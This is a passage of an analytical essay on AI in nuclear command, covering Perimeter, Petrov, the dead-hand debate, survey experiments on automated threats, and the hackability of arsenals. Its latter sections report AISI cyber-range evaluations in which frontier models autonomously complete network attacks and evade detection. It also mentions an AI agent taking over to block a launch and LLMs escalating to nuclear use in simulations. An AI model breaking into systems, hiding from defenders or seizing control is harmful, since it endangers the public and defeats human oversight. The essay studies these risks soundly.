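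Cotton told the senators that the United States would keep a human "in the loop" for every action critical to "informing and executing" a presidential decision on nuclear weapons, and a policy statement in the defence act for 2025 takes a similar position. "Informing" is a broad term, and no person inspects every radar return, so the promise depends on which steps officials regard as critical. The workshop participants knew of no official guidance or measurements for deciding whether a proposed use of AI in nuclear command was acceptable.

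They rated maintenance and early warning with rule-based AI as low-risk, and planning, targeting and advice to leaders as higher-risk. That ranking makes sense if the main worry is that a machine will fire a weapon, but it is less convincing if the worry is deception, because a false picture of an attack would most likely enter through early warning.

### Is nuclear AI moving slowly or quickly?

Scharre and Depp, who had written about AI and nuclear stability two years earlier, told the defence website War on the Rocks in June 2026 that AI in nuclear operations was "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon. They said some work continued, for example on the cybersecurity of nuclear command, but the department was concentrating on AI for intelligence analysis, planning, conventional operations and office work.

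The age of the nuclear systems helps to explain this. Workshop participants with government experience said that much of the equipment was too outdated to run AI. They also said that people in nuclear command are unwilling to take risks.

The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* gives a more alarming account, arguing from contracts, government documents and commanders' statements that the AI the United States used against Iran in 2026 is now coming to the nuclear arsenal. Its main concern is "left of launch" operations, which try to stop an enemy missile before it leaves the ground by cyberattack, sabotage or bombing. AI could help predict the launch and find the launcher.

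One of the magazine's examples is Rhombus Power, which has a $200 million US Air Force contract for an AI platform for strategic decisions. Its prediction product reportedly made about 32,000 predictions in 2023, of which 25,000 were accurate, a success rate of 78 percent with about 19 wrong predictions a day. The rate is of little use for judging the product's value in nuclear warning unless one knows what it was predicting. A program could do well on routine troop movements and be useless at recognising preparations for a nuclear launch, which are rare. Rhombus officials also claim that they helped to calm a flare-up between India and Pakistan by showing that activity at Pakistani bases, which might have looked like nuclear escalation, was not.

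These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because Scharre and Depp were discussing AI inside nuclear operations, while most of the New Republic's evidence concerns intelligence tools aimed at other countries' forces. Neither account places AI close to an American launch order. Still, the intelligence tools fit Shanahan's expectation that AI would reach nuclear decisions through neighbouring systems. The workshop report adds that AI may enter nuclear command by default as ordinary computing comes to depend on it, in which case it might get there without anyone deciding to let it in.

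AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) argues that the decision to launch will stay with people. It quotes a study's conclusion that nuclear command systems have for decades "synthesized automation but not autonomy", meaning that machines carry out steps people set in advance but do not choose what to do.

The essay gives political and military reasons for expecting this to continue. Political leaders are very confident in their own judgement and would not hand over the most important decision of their lives, and voters would punish a democratic leader who proposed it. Armies want AI for finding and hitting thousands of moving targets week after week, but nuclear plans mostly concern large targets chosen beforehand. There is also no data from real nuclear wars to train a system on, and nobody has found a reliable way to stop an opponent from manipulating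 an AI's inputs.

This argument is persuasive for a leader who is alive and in touch with the armed forces, but less so for a system meant for use after the leader's death, because a leader who builds one gives up no power while living. The distinction between automation and autonomy matters less for software capture than for accidents. An intruder may even prefer a fixed rule, since its behaviour is easier to predict.

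### What is known about China and Russia

The limited evidence on China suggests that it is not moving toward automated launch. According to AI Frontiers, a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals published by the Chinese military found none for nuclear decisions. A secret project would be unlikely to appear in a published request, so this finding is weaker than the sample size suggests. A better argument may be that only the chairman of the Central Military Commission can order a launch, and that the Chinese military wants AI partly so that Beijing can direct operations more closely.

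China might nevertheless have reasons to automate more. Some workshop participants thought it was enlarging its arsenal because it feared for the survival of its forces. American AI that searches sensor images could threaten China's mobile missile launchers, and Chinese AI might track the searchers and help the launchers hide. The participants also thought each country assumed the other was pursuing nuclear AI to its disadvantage. Hays advises the United States to prepare for China and Russia to build more sophisticated AI into nuclear command, but does not report that either has done so.

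Even less is publicly known about Russia's current systems. A ChinaTalk discussion with two former American officials included the claim that Russia needs an automated nuclear chain of command and the United States does not. Of the five longest-established nuclear powers, only Russia has not made a political commitment to human control of nuclear decisions. It also has a history of partly automating retaliation.

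### Perimeter, the Soviet "Dead Hand"

The Soviet Union built Perimeter during the Cold War so that it could retaliate even if an American attack killed its leaders. The usual account of how it worked appears in Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop*, who take it from a 2009 description by Thompson:

1. Someone turned the system on. It did not act on its own before that.
2. A network of radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors looked for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory.
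3. If the sensors registered one, the system checked whether it still had a working communications link to the Soviet leadership.
4. If the link was dead, the system treated the leaders as dead too, and transferred the authority to launch to a lower-level official in a protected bunker.

The system's existence and purpose are well established, but how automatic it was is less certain. Schwartz and Horowitz say in their abstract that the Soviet Union deployed an automated launch system, call it "semiautonomous" in their introduction, and elsewhere list it as a case of giving launch authority to lower-level commanders. Whether a fully automatic version ever existed is disputed, as is the system's condition today.

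How automated Perimeter was depends on how much discretion the official in the bunker had. If that person could assess the situation and refuse to fire, Perimeter was a form of pre-delegation in which a machine determined the timing. If the official had orders to fire as soon as the authority arrived, it was automated retaliation in most respects. In either case the official would have had little independent information, because by then the link to Moscow was down and the evidence of an attack came from the same sensors that had triggered the transfer of authority.

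A false missile warning could not have triggered Perimeter by itself, because the system required an actual nuclear explosion. This made it safer in that respect than a plan to launch on warning. It may also have made Soviet leaders more willing to wait out a doubtful alarm, if they trusted that retaliation would happen even if they were killed. But lost communications do not prove that leaders are dead. A single nuclear explosion, deliberate or accidental, combined with a communications failure would have met both of the system's conditions while the leaders were alive and perhaps trying to prevent a war.

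### What Petrov did

On 26 September 1983 the Soviet early-warning system reported that the United States had launched five Minuteman missiles, which were within 20 minutes of Soviet territory. Procedure required the officer on duty, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, to report the warning to his superiors, but he judged it a computer error and did not pass it on.

Petrov thought that an effective first strike would need far more than five missiles, according to RTVI's *Американский Think Tank*, a Russian-language summary of an article by the political scientist Nathan Orlando in the journal *Survival*. The warning didn't fit what he knew about how a sensible enemy would behave, and that knowledge did not come from the sensors.

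An engineer could have programmed a computer to apply the same rule and flag any apparent attack of fewer than, say, fifty missiles as suspect. But somebody would have had to think of the rule beforehand, and an enemy who learned of it could have kept an attack below that number. An experienced officer can notice that something is wrong without having expected that particular fault.

An earlier false alarm shows the same weakness in machines. On 5 October 1960, according to Orlando, a radar station in Greenland warned the North American air defence command of a Soviet missile attack with a probability of 99.9 percent. The radar had detected the Moon rising over Norway. The station corrected the mistake before the command informed the President. The calculation was wrong because it covered only the sources of radar echoes that its designers had thought of, which did not include the Moon.

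Petrov's role is easy to overstate, because he had no launch button and other people stood between his desk and a Soviet order. Orlando believes those people would almost certainly have launched if he had reported the warning, given how tense relations were. Schwartz and Horowitz say only that a report could have led to immediate retaliation, which is as much as the evidence supports. Petrov was also taking a risk, because if the warning had been real, his silence would have left the Soviet Union less time to respond.

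Having a person in Petrov's position does not always help. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser with the Aegis combat system, shot down an Iranian airliner. Hays uses the case to show how automation can speed up events until people have no real chance to deliberate. Like Shanahan, he worries about automation bias under time pressure. Petrov's check worked because he had time to think, a reason to be suspicious, and the nerve to disobey a procedure, but a launch chain could keep a person in his position who has none of these.

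### The case for an American dead hand

In 2019 Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin proposed in War on the Rocks that the United States might need an "automated strategic response system based on artificial intelligence". In a 2024 article they argued that America needed a dead hand more than ever.

They argue that stealthy cruise missiles, hypersonic weapons and nuclear-armed underwater drones could reduce the warning of an attack so much that the President would have no time to decide. An enemy that believed it could destroy the American command system before any orders went out would no longer be deterred, however many American weapons survived. In their view, a system that retaliated without waiting for the President would remove the reason to attack, because the enemy could no longer hope to prevent retaliation. Orlando opposes the idea, but says its main attraction is that retaliation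 would be certain even if part of the command system failed. He thinks new weapons could cut the time for a decision to as little as three minutes.

The argument is about preventing an attack, so it does not require anyone to want retaliation for its own sake. It also addresses the weakness in command systems that Arceneaux pointed out, and Perimeter is a precedent for it.

It treats two problems as one, though. If the fear is that American missiles will be destroyed in their silos, a machine would have to fire them on warning, before any explosion. It would have only minutes to tell a real attack from a false one, the task in which the machines of 1960 and 1983 failed. If the fear is that the leaders will be killed, speed is less important, because submarines can retaliate later, but they need an order. Britain deals with this by having each Prime Minister write a "letter of last resort"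 to the captain of every missile submarine, with instructions to follow if all communication is lost. These letters serve part of the purpose of a dead hand without using software. Hays says there is no public evidence that American submarines carry anything similar.

Most of the other objections concern reliability, beginning with the lack of data from real nuclear wars. Schwartz and Horowitz mention the Boeing 737 MAX, whose automated flight-control software caused fatal crashes in 2018 and 2019, even though aviation allows far more testing than nuclear war does. In 2010, automated trading programs contributed to a stock-market crash within minutes, before people could step in. The market later recovered, but the destruction of a city by a nuclear weapon could not be undone.

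In another example, Soviet intelligence used a computer program called VRYAN to estimate the risk of an American first strike. Its operators gave it selected information that tended to confirm what they already believed about American aggression, so its estimates reflected their fears. The program contributed to the war scare of 1983, when Soviet nuclear forces went to higher readiness during a NATO exercise called Able Archer. VRYAN could not launch weapons, but connecting a program like it to them would have made its operators' prejudice much more dangerous.

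Modern AI might analyse the evidence better than VRYAN did, but there is little sign yet that anyone should trust it with such a choice. AI Frontiers reports that in a King's College London study, large language models placed in simulated international crises resorted to nuclear weapons 95 percent of the time. A simulation is a poor guide to how a system built for the purpose would behave, but the result suggests that caution would not be the default.

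The workshop participants raised a more practical objection, which is that there are other ways to give the President more time, including changes in doctrine, and nobody seems to have compared their risks with those of AI. AI could even reduce the time available, because leaders who receive an analysis sooner may feel they have to act sooner.

### Automation as a threat

Lowther and McGiffin wanted automation for defence, but a state could also use it to coerce others. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) suggest in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* that a country that is losing a conventional war, or fears losing one quickly, might automate its nuclear weapons to make its threats more believable.

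The theory comes from the economist Thomas Schelling, who compared nuclear crises to a game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. One way to win is to throw the steering wheel out of the window where the other driver can see it. Nuclear threats against a nuclear-armed state are hard to believe because carrying them out would be suicidal, and a leader can always back down at the last minute. A program's calculations include the costs of nuclear war only if somebody has put them there. A leader could therefore, in theory, make a threat more believable by handing the decision to a program and giving up the chance to back down.

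Schwartz and Horowitz tested this in three survey experiments in Britain. Participants read about an imaginary Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030. In the first version, Vladimir Putin warned NATO against using missiles or strike aircraft, without mentioning nuclear weapons. Participants then read a second version, in which he threatened to fire at least one nuclear weapon at Britain and other European countries if NATO used them. Some participants read that Putin kept control of the decision, and others that an AI system would launch automatically if Russian sensors detected the NATO attack. After each version, participants estimated the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon and said whether they would support using missiles or aircraft anyway.

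The first experiment, in September 2023, involved 800 members of the public. Those who read about the automated threat put the chance of a Russian nuclear attack 12.3 percentage points higher than those who read about the threat that Putin controlled. In the automated group, 20 percent "strongly opposed" crossing his line, compared with 10.9 percent in the other group. Automation also raised the perceived chance of an accidental Russian launch by more than 13 points.

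That first experiment used rather strong wording, telling participants that a computer "rather than Putin" would make the final decision. Schwartz and Horowitz removed this phrase when they repeated the experiment with about 1,060 people in February 2024. Automation still made the threat more credible. Its effect on whether people wanted to back down went in the expected direction but was no longer statistically significant.

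In the third experiment, the polling company YouGov surveyed 117 members of parliament in October 2024. Because so few people were available, each read all three versions of the threat, with the two nuclear versions in random order.

| Answers from 117 MPs | No explicit nuclear threat | Nuclear threat, Putin decides | Nuclear threat, automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated chance that Russia uses a nuclear weapon if NATO crosses the line | 34.3% | 38.5% | 39.1% |
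| Opposition to crossing the line, on a 7-point scale | 2.5 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| Estimated chance of an accidental launch | not asked | 26.3% | 28.2% |

The MPs did not find the automated threat significantly more believable than the other nuclear threat, or significantly more likely to cause an accident. Yet they were about 9 percentage points less likely to support crossing Putin's line when the threat was automated, a difference of ten or eleven people in a group of 117.

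Oddly, automation made some MPs more willing to give in without making them think an attack was more likely. Schwartz and Horowitz offer two explanations. The MPs may have been less sure of their estimates when the threat came from an unfamiliar machine that nobody could bargain with, and preferred not to take the risk. Or they may have felt that an automated threat would give them a better excuse to offer voters for backing down. The experiment cannot show which explanation is right. The result may also be partly due to chance, since it was the only one of the three comparisons between automated and human-controlled threats that was statistically significant.

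Automation also mattered less than making the nuclear threat explicit. Among the MPs, replacing the vague warning with the automated threat changed opposition by 0.56 points on the seven-point scale, and automation accounted for only about a third of that change. In every study, automation did not change most participants' minds.

The three experiments are also limited because they all used one country and one crisis, and because answering a survey is very unlike facing a real ultimatum. MPs know more about politics than the average citizen, but few would take part in the actual decision. Reading the two nuclear threats one after the other may have drawn the MPs' attention to the difference between them, although Schwartz and Horowitz cite research that finds little distortion from such designs.

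The greatest difficulty is that the scenario told the MPs that British and American intelligence had confirmed the automated system existed and was switched on. A real government would have to work this out for itself. Schwartz and Horowitz acknowledge that a state could hardly prove its claim by publishing the code, since its enemies might find a weakness there. It would also have good reason to bluff, because a convincing lie would bring the benefits of automation without the danger. Schwartz and Horowitz think a reasonable possibility of automation may be enough to frighten an opponent. But the MPs were only slightly moved by a system they had been told was real, and doubt would presumably reduce the effect further.

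### The cost of a threat nobody can call off

Schelling's driver gains an advantage only if the steering wheel is really gone. A leader who can cancel an automated launch can still back down, so the opponent has a reason to wait and see whether the leader will. Giving up more control therefore makes the threat more believable.

A fully automated threat would be so dangerous if captured because, by design, it meets three of the four conditions under which control of the software amounts to control of the weapons. The software can fire the weapons, and its owner has removed the people who might refuse and given up the power to intervene. The only remaining safeguard is keeping intruders out.

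Deception would also become more powerful, because no leader would have to believe the false report. In the Estonian scenario, the machine fires when its sensors report NATO missiles or aircraft. An intruder who faked that report would not have to defeat any codes, because the system would be authorized to use them. Someone who wanted Russia and NATO to destroy each other would not need to control a Russian weapon or choose its target.

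A sensible state would add a way to cancel the launch, but this would make the threat less credible and give an intruder something else to attack. An enemy who captured the cancel signal could use it to prevent retaliation. Someone at the workshop also raised the possibility of an AI agent taking over and preventing a launch. Leaving out the cancel signal removes the danger of its capture, but the state then has no way to stop a mistaken launch.

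Perimeter was a compromise between these dangers. It apparently stayed off until somebody activated it, waited for physical evidence of an explosion, and left the last step to a person. Each feature made it harder to misuse but would also have made it less effective for the kind of threat Schwartz and Horowitz studied.

### When would automation be worth the risk?

Suppose a country faces a 0.1 percent chance each year of an attack that destroys its leadership, and an automated system would deter half of these attacks, reducing the chance to 0.05 percent. These figures are invented, and real ones would be guesses. If a launch that no legitimate leader wanted would be as bad as an attack, automation is worthwhile only if it adds less than 0.05 percentage points to the annual chance of such a launch.

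That allowance has to cover both malfunctions and capture. If each adds 0.02 percent, the total yearly risk falls from 0.1 to 0.09 percent, and the country is slightly safer. If capture adds 0.04 percent, the total rises to 0.11 percent. A small error in estimating how secure the software is can therefore lead a state to adopt a system that makes it less safe, or to reject one that would make it safer.

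A risk of 0.05 percent a year means one mistaken launch every 2,000 years on average. To show with 95 percent confidence that a system was at least that safe, its owner would need about 6,000 years of operation without a failure. Engineers could run simulated attacks much faster, but they would test only for the failures they thought of. Simulations in 1960 would not have included the rising Moon, which a US early-warning radar mistook for a missile attack that year. Testing is even less useful against capture, because an intruder looks for the cases that the testers missed.

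Treating a mistaken launch as no worse than the attack the system was meant to deter probably favours automation. A mistaken launch at a nuclear-armed rival would bring retaliation, so both countries would suffer. If it is twice as bad as the attack, the allowance falls to 0.025 percent a year. The allowance falls by the same amount if the rival builds an identical system in response, because each country is then exposed to the mistakes of both systems.

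The case for automation is stronger under other assumptions. A state could switch the system on only in a crisis, as the Soviet Union apparently planned to do. If the system were on for one week a year and still prevented the same number of attacks, its owner could tolerate a daily risk about 52 times as high as if it ran all year. But a crisis is also when operators are most likely to misread an alarm and when an intruder would most want to set one off. An automated system might also reduce mistaken launches by people if it let leaders wait for actual explosions.

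The benefit depends entirely on what the rival believes, because an automated system cannot block an attack and retaliation cannot undo the deaths. A working system that the rival doubts carries all of the risk and deters nobody. If the rival believes a bluff, the state gets the whole reduction from 0.1 to 0.05 percent with no risk of a mistaken launch by a machine. Bluffing therefore looks like the best choice, which is also why a rival should be sceptical. A bluff can still do harm because, as the workshop participants feared, states may assume the worst about each other's automation and escalate a crisis as a result.

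## Could an outsider break into an arsenal's software?

How much capture adds to the risk of automation depends on how hard the software is to break into, and there is little public evidence on that. No government has confirmed that an outsider ever took command of its nuclear weapons through software. This is only mildly reassuring, because a government would have good reason to hide such a breach and might not know about it. The available evidence comes from audits, one famous equipment failure, sabotage of other countries' nuclear and missile programmes, and recent tests of AI models on simulated networks.

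### WarGames, fifty silent missiles and the auditors

In the 1983 film *WarGames*, the Pentagon finds that too many missile officers would refuse to turn their launch keys, and gives the job to a computer. A teenager looking for unreleased games accidentally dials into the computer, which shows NORAD staff a false Soviet attack (deception) and then starts working out the launch codes (seizure). *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability*, an article in the *Texas National Security Review*, credits the film with leading President Reagan to order the Department of Defense's first study of its own cyber vulnerability. Lindsay writes more cautiously that a screening "allegedly" prompted the first executive order on the security of government computers. The episode is evidence of official concern more than of any particular weakness.

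In October 2010 launch crews in Wyoming lost contact with about fifty Minuteman III missiles, a ninth of the American land-based force, for most of an hour. The cause was a hardware fault, not an attack. Asked in Inkstick's *Can you hack a nuke* when hacking began to feel like a threat to nuclear security, Allison Pytlak of the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, points to that day. The fault is relevant to denial because a single failure cut off about fifty missiles at once, and an attacker might hope to cause something similar. It did not let anyone launch the missiles, and it would not have saved an enemy from retaliation, because the other missiles, the submarines and the bombers still had their own communication links.

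The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reviewed several years of weapons security tests in *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018). Military testers had found serious weaknesses in nearly all the weapon systems then under development. One two-person team got into a system within an hour and had full control of it within a day. Another team put a message on the operators' screens telling them to insert two quarters to continue. Some officials responsible for the weapons dismissed the results as unrealistic.

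The auditors did not name the systems, so outsiders can't tell whether any of them was nuclear. An intruder with full control of a weapon's computers could at least deny its operators the use of it. An intruder may also be able to deceive them, since someone who can put a prank message about quarters on a screen may be able to put a false reading there.

In 2022 the same office examined the National Nuclear Security Administration, which builds and maintains American warheads. It found that the agency had not fully adopted six basic practices for managing cyber risk, and that its contractors checked their subcontractors inconsistently. The auditors were describing lapses in routine security and did not claim that anyone had got into a warhead. But these lapses matter for all three results, because people who make or service a part have access that outsiders lack.

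### Stuxnet and "left of launch"

Stuxnet, which came to light in 2010, is the best-documented case of software sabotaging a nuclear programme. It damaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz while the operators' displays showed normal readings. Lindsay treats it as an American and Israeli operation. Keeping the plant disconnected from the internet was not enough to keep the software out.

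However, Natanz was an easier target than an arsenal in two ways. Its industrial controllers were commercial products that the attackers could buy and study. Its centrifuges also spun for months, so the sabotage could work slowly and be mistaken for bad engineering. A missile in a silo sits idle most of the time, so sabotage would have to stay hidden, perhaps for years, and then work the first time anyone tried to launch. Even at Natanz the damage did not last, because Iran replaced the machines and kept enriching uranium.

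"Left of launch" operations, which target missiles still on the ground, come closer to the weapons themselves. Lindsay cites a report that the United States may have used cyber and electronic warfare to "remotely manipulate data inside" North Korea's missile systems, apparently to hold back the programme. Sabotage would explain why many North Korean missiles failed in tests in 2016, but so would new engines and hurried testing. In 2017 the country successfully tested missiles with the range to reach the United States, so any sabotage campaign at most delayed the programme.

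Lindsay describes left-of-launch methods as "fraught with difficulty". Sabotaging a missile test also achieves less than stopping a launch in wartime. The owner loses one missile and some months in peacetime, and the attacker can try again at the next test. To stop a wartime launch, the attacker would have to succeed on a day the other side chose.

During the Cold War, an American programme called Canopy Wing combined electronic warfare with information operations to degrade Soviet control of nuclear and conventional forces, a form of denial. Warsaw Pact officials learned of it through espionage and later recalled "ice-cold shivers". In 2007 Israel reportedly used cyber operations to disable Syrian air defences during its raid on a nuclear facility. Those defences were conventional, but the case is relevant to both denial and deception, because an air defence network that fails to show an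 attack misleads its owner as well as failing to stop the aircraft.

None of these operations enabled an outsider to fire somebody else's nuclear weapon. That may partly reflect what governments wanted, since states have strong reasons to disable or spy on a rival's missiles and hardly any reason to launch them.

### What AI has changed

Stuxnet took skilled people, time and money. AI could reduce the need for all three, and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has measured by how much. It uses cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where a model tries to carry out a whole attack. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, describes a range called The Last Ones, where the model attempts a 32-step attack on a corporate network. AISI estimates that the attack would take a person 20 hours. Anthropic's Claude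 Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it. On average, it completed 22 steps, and the next best model completed 16.

A second range, Cooling Tower, simulates an industrial control system, so it resembles weapons equipment a little more. Mythos Preview failed it at first. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 failed too, and that both models got stuck on the ordinary computing steps before reaching the control system. Their failures therefore don't show whether unusual machinery would stop them. By May, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed both ranges.

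| Range | Model | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | none |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

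Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives an earlier figure of 2 in 10 for GPT-5.5 on The Last Ones. With so few attempts, the difference between 2 and 3 means very little.

The last three rows come from a much harder test, which AISI published on 1 December 2026. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated company network with stronger security than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way in. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that AISI spent five months designing, building and securing the network, and that a model solved it the first time AISI used it. The run counts in the table are from Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*.

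The models had a goal but no instructions for reaching it. They formed hypotheses about how the defences worked, tested them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour on its earlier ranges. It matters more for nuclear systems than the success rate does, because anyone attacking custom-built equipment would have to do original research on it. The median run of GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

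Some features of the test made it too easy. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, one of the usual Windows protections was off for technical reasons, and no human or AI defenders responded to the attack. A configuration mistake also let the models reach protected internal services from the start, although they had no login details. But AISI calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling", since bigger budgets, better tools or a human guide might have improved them. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that Peter Haigh, deputy technology chief of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), thinks the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. He also warns against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation.

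Three months earlier, OpenAI itself had rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity in *Path to Astra* (2026), the first of its models to reach that level. A model qualifies if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, critical real-world systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. In expert-led tests, Astra broke out of a hardened web browser and took full control of a hardened operating system.

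*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, which tested the model with OpenAI, gives a more qualified account. It reports that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges on real software and hardware, against 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra solved none of the challenges in the hardest category, "Elite", and had no success against "fully hardened" targets. The two accounts are compatible if "hardened" covers a wide range of protection. A modern browser is hardened in the sense that its makers have worked for years to keep attackers out, but unlike a missile's launch equipment, it has to open pages written by strangers.

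Irregular also measured evasion, the ability to avoid detection. Astra scored 52 percent, against 51 for its predecessor, although it improved on nearly everything else. This lack of progress would be a nuisance for most criminals, but it could be decisive for someone trying to keep hidden access to a nuclear system, because the owner can cut off any access it discovers.

### Why a missile field is not a company network

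AISI's tests begin with the model already connected to the target network. An outsider attacking an isolated military system would first need a person, a supplier or a piece of equipment to carry the software in. To steer the attack, the outsider would also need a way to get information back out. In principle, an AI that made its own decisions would not need this. But the most capable models require far more computing power than a decades-old missile computer has, so for now they would be more useful for preparing an attack from outside than for running one inside the system.

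An outsider would also have difficulty practicing the attack. Astra found its flaws in browsers, databases and phones, which anyone can obtain and attack thousands of times without consequences. Launch-control software is not for sale, and an intruder without a copy has to work from stolen documents or learn on the live system, where a mistake may set off an alarm. Lindsay points out that almost every cyber operation needs custom engineering for its target and extensive intelligence beforehand, possibly including human spies. AI has made the engineering easier, but there is less evidence that it has made the spying easier.

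Zero Energy represented a company that does sensitive commercial research. A defence contractor's office is more like that than a missile silo is, so the results apply most directly to the places where people design and document nuclear equipment. A break-in there would not give an attacker control of any weapon, but it might reveal how a custom-built system works. Such systems are hard to attack because outsiders lack that knowledge.

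Retries also make the models look more capable than they are. A success rate of 6 in 10 is excellent for an attacker who can start again after each failure, but much less good for one who gets a single chance. Even 12 successes out of 12 are compatible with a true rate as low as about 78 percent, at the usual 95 percent level of confidence. A general trying to prevent a rival from launching its missiles would want better odds than that, on equipment the model had seen before.

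Finally, some of the equipment is analogue, so it has no program that an outsider could rewrite remotely. This protects only the parts of the system that remain analogue. It also protects less well against deception than against an outsider taking control of the equipment, because a circuit that works correctly can still carry a false signal.

### Are the weapons on a network?

Goldstein and Salib (2025), a philosopher and a law professor, write in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* that American nuclear weapons "are not networked" and "cannot be directly hacked". The first nuclear weapons contained no computing equipment, and a bomb still needs little more than explosives that drive fissile material together with enough force. Missiles use microprocessors for tasks such as guidance, but Goldstein and Salib think the missiles could operate on 1950s technology. They warn against imagining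 an AI powerful enough to do any task.

Goldstein and Salib are probably right that the warhead is not networked, but that description is too strong for the whole arsenal. The missiles may be off the internet, yet they are on a network of their own. Crews lost contact with fifty missiles in 2010, which was possible only because something connected the crews to them. Goldstein and Salib also allow that advanced AI might be able to attack the systems that transmit launch orders.

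On the other side, Inkstick's presenter, Laicie Heeley, says that nuclear weapons and their command systems are all vulnerable because they all use computers. That doesn't follow either, since a computer may contain flaws that no outsider can reach, or that an outsider can reach but not use to do anything important.

The better argument against relying on isolation is that an arsenal cannot be completely isolated and still do its job. If no message can reach a weapon, a President cannot order anyone to fire it. Positive control therefore requires a way for messages to get in, and the owner has to make sure that only the right ones have any effect. Warning systems have to be even more open, because they must take in information from the outside world, including whatever an enemy chooses to show them.

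Equipment also arrives from outside and needs repair. Lindsay says research, testing and procurement must be monitored for security, because every sensor, link and processor passes through them before it enters service. Isolation therefore depends on thousands of people following procedures for decades, which is a different kind of assurance from a physical gap. This doesn't prove that a route exists from a supplier's office to a launch order.

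Isolation also protects against the three results to different degrees. It protects best against seizure, since an intruder who crosses the gap still faces the codes and crews. It helps less against denial, because an attacker may only need to jam or break the links that cross the gap. It helps least against deception, because false information can enter through the same sensors and reports as true information.

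### What digital modernisation changes

Replacing analogue equipment with digital gives an intruder more code to attack. It can also weaken the protection that the old systems got from being unusual. If a new command system uses a commercial processor or operating system, an attacker can buy the same product and have a model search it for flaws, much as Irregular did with its databases and phones. The rest of the system may still be secret, but the attacker can practise on the commercial part.

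The old equipment was not necessarily safe. Haigh advises organisations to take older systems offline if nobody can scan, patch or monitor them properly, and plenty of nuclear equipment probably fits that description. Modern systems can use better cryptography to check who sent a message and can keep records that reveal tampering, and Lindsay lists both as benefits for nuclear command. An old circuit may be harder to break into remotely, but its owner may get no sign that someone has interfered with it.

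A mixture of old and new systems may be the worst arrangement. ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'* describes energy companies and other critical industries that run old systems nobody meant to connect to the internet. Connecting such a system ends its isolation without giving it the defences of a new one. A nuclear force that modernises piece by piece over twenty years will run such a mixture for a long time.

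The new network's layout also affects how vulnerable it is, a point that *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* argues most writing on the subject overlooks. A network that routes everything through a few large hubs is efficient and easy to control, but losing one hub can bring down much of the rest. A network with many small nodes and several paths between them keeps working after many failures, but it is expensive and less suited to keeping secrets. Designers understandably prefer central control, since only one person can order an American launch.

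The article draws partly on how networks respond when nodes fail at random. An intruder would instead choose the most useful node, so even a network with many paths may have weak points that a random test would miss. The article also considers whether nuclear and conventional forces share a network. Attackers can more easily tell what they are attacking when the networks are separate, which helps anyone targeting the nuclear one, but a shared network makes it harder to confine an attack to conventional forces. The article's safest design, many small nodes on a separate nuclear network, is also the least efficient and most expensive.

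### AI for the defence

Defenders can use the same models. Mozilla used Mythos Preview to find 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser, according to TechRadar's *Mythos and friends could be a 'net positive' for UK cyber security*. An earlier model had found 22 in version 148, though the comparison is rough because the versions differ. Mozilla's technology chief, Bobby Holley, concluded that defenders "finally have a chance to win, decisively". The British government has tried the same approach on its own systems. ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* reports that two pilot schemes helped officials find and fix more than 1,000 vulnerabilities.

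Better tools for both attackers and defenders need not cancel out. Suppose a system has 20 serious flaws, and its owner finds and fixes 10. If an intruder has a 10 percent chance of finding each remaining flaw, the chance of finding at least one is 65 percent. Now suppose that AI lets the owner fix 18 flaws but raises the intruder's chance of finding each remaining one to 50 percent. The intruder's chance of finding at least one is then 75 percent, slightly higher than before despite the extra repairs. If the owner fixes one more, it drops to 50 percent.

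The example assumes the two searches are unrelated. If both sides use similar models, the intruder will tend to look where the owner has already made repairs, so searching first is an advantage. The owner of an arsenal should usually be able to search first, because it has designs that an outsider lacks.

But the owner also has to make the repairs, and here nuclear forces are at a disadvantage. Haigh now tells organisations to fix vulnerabilities within hours. Nobody should change a nuclear command system's software that quickly, since a bad repair could itself stop a valid order or let an invalid one through. In the example, if the owner knows about 19 flaws but has fixed only 10 when the intruder arrives with the better tools, the intruder's search has a 99.9 percent chance of success. The owner's search also produces a list of unrepaired weaknesses, which an intruder would have good reason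 to steal.

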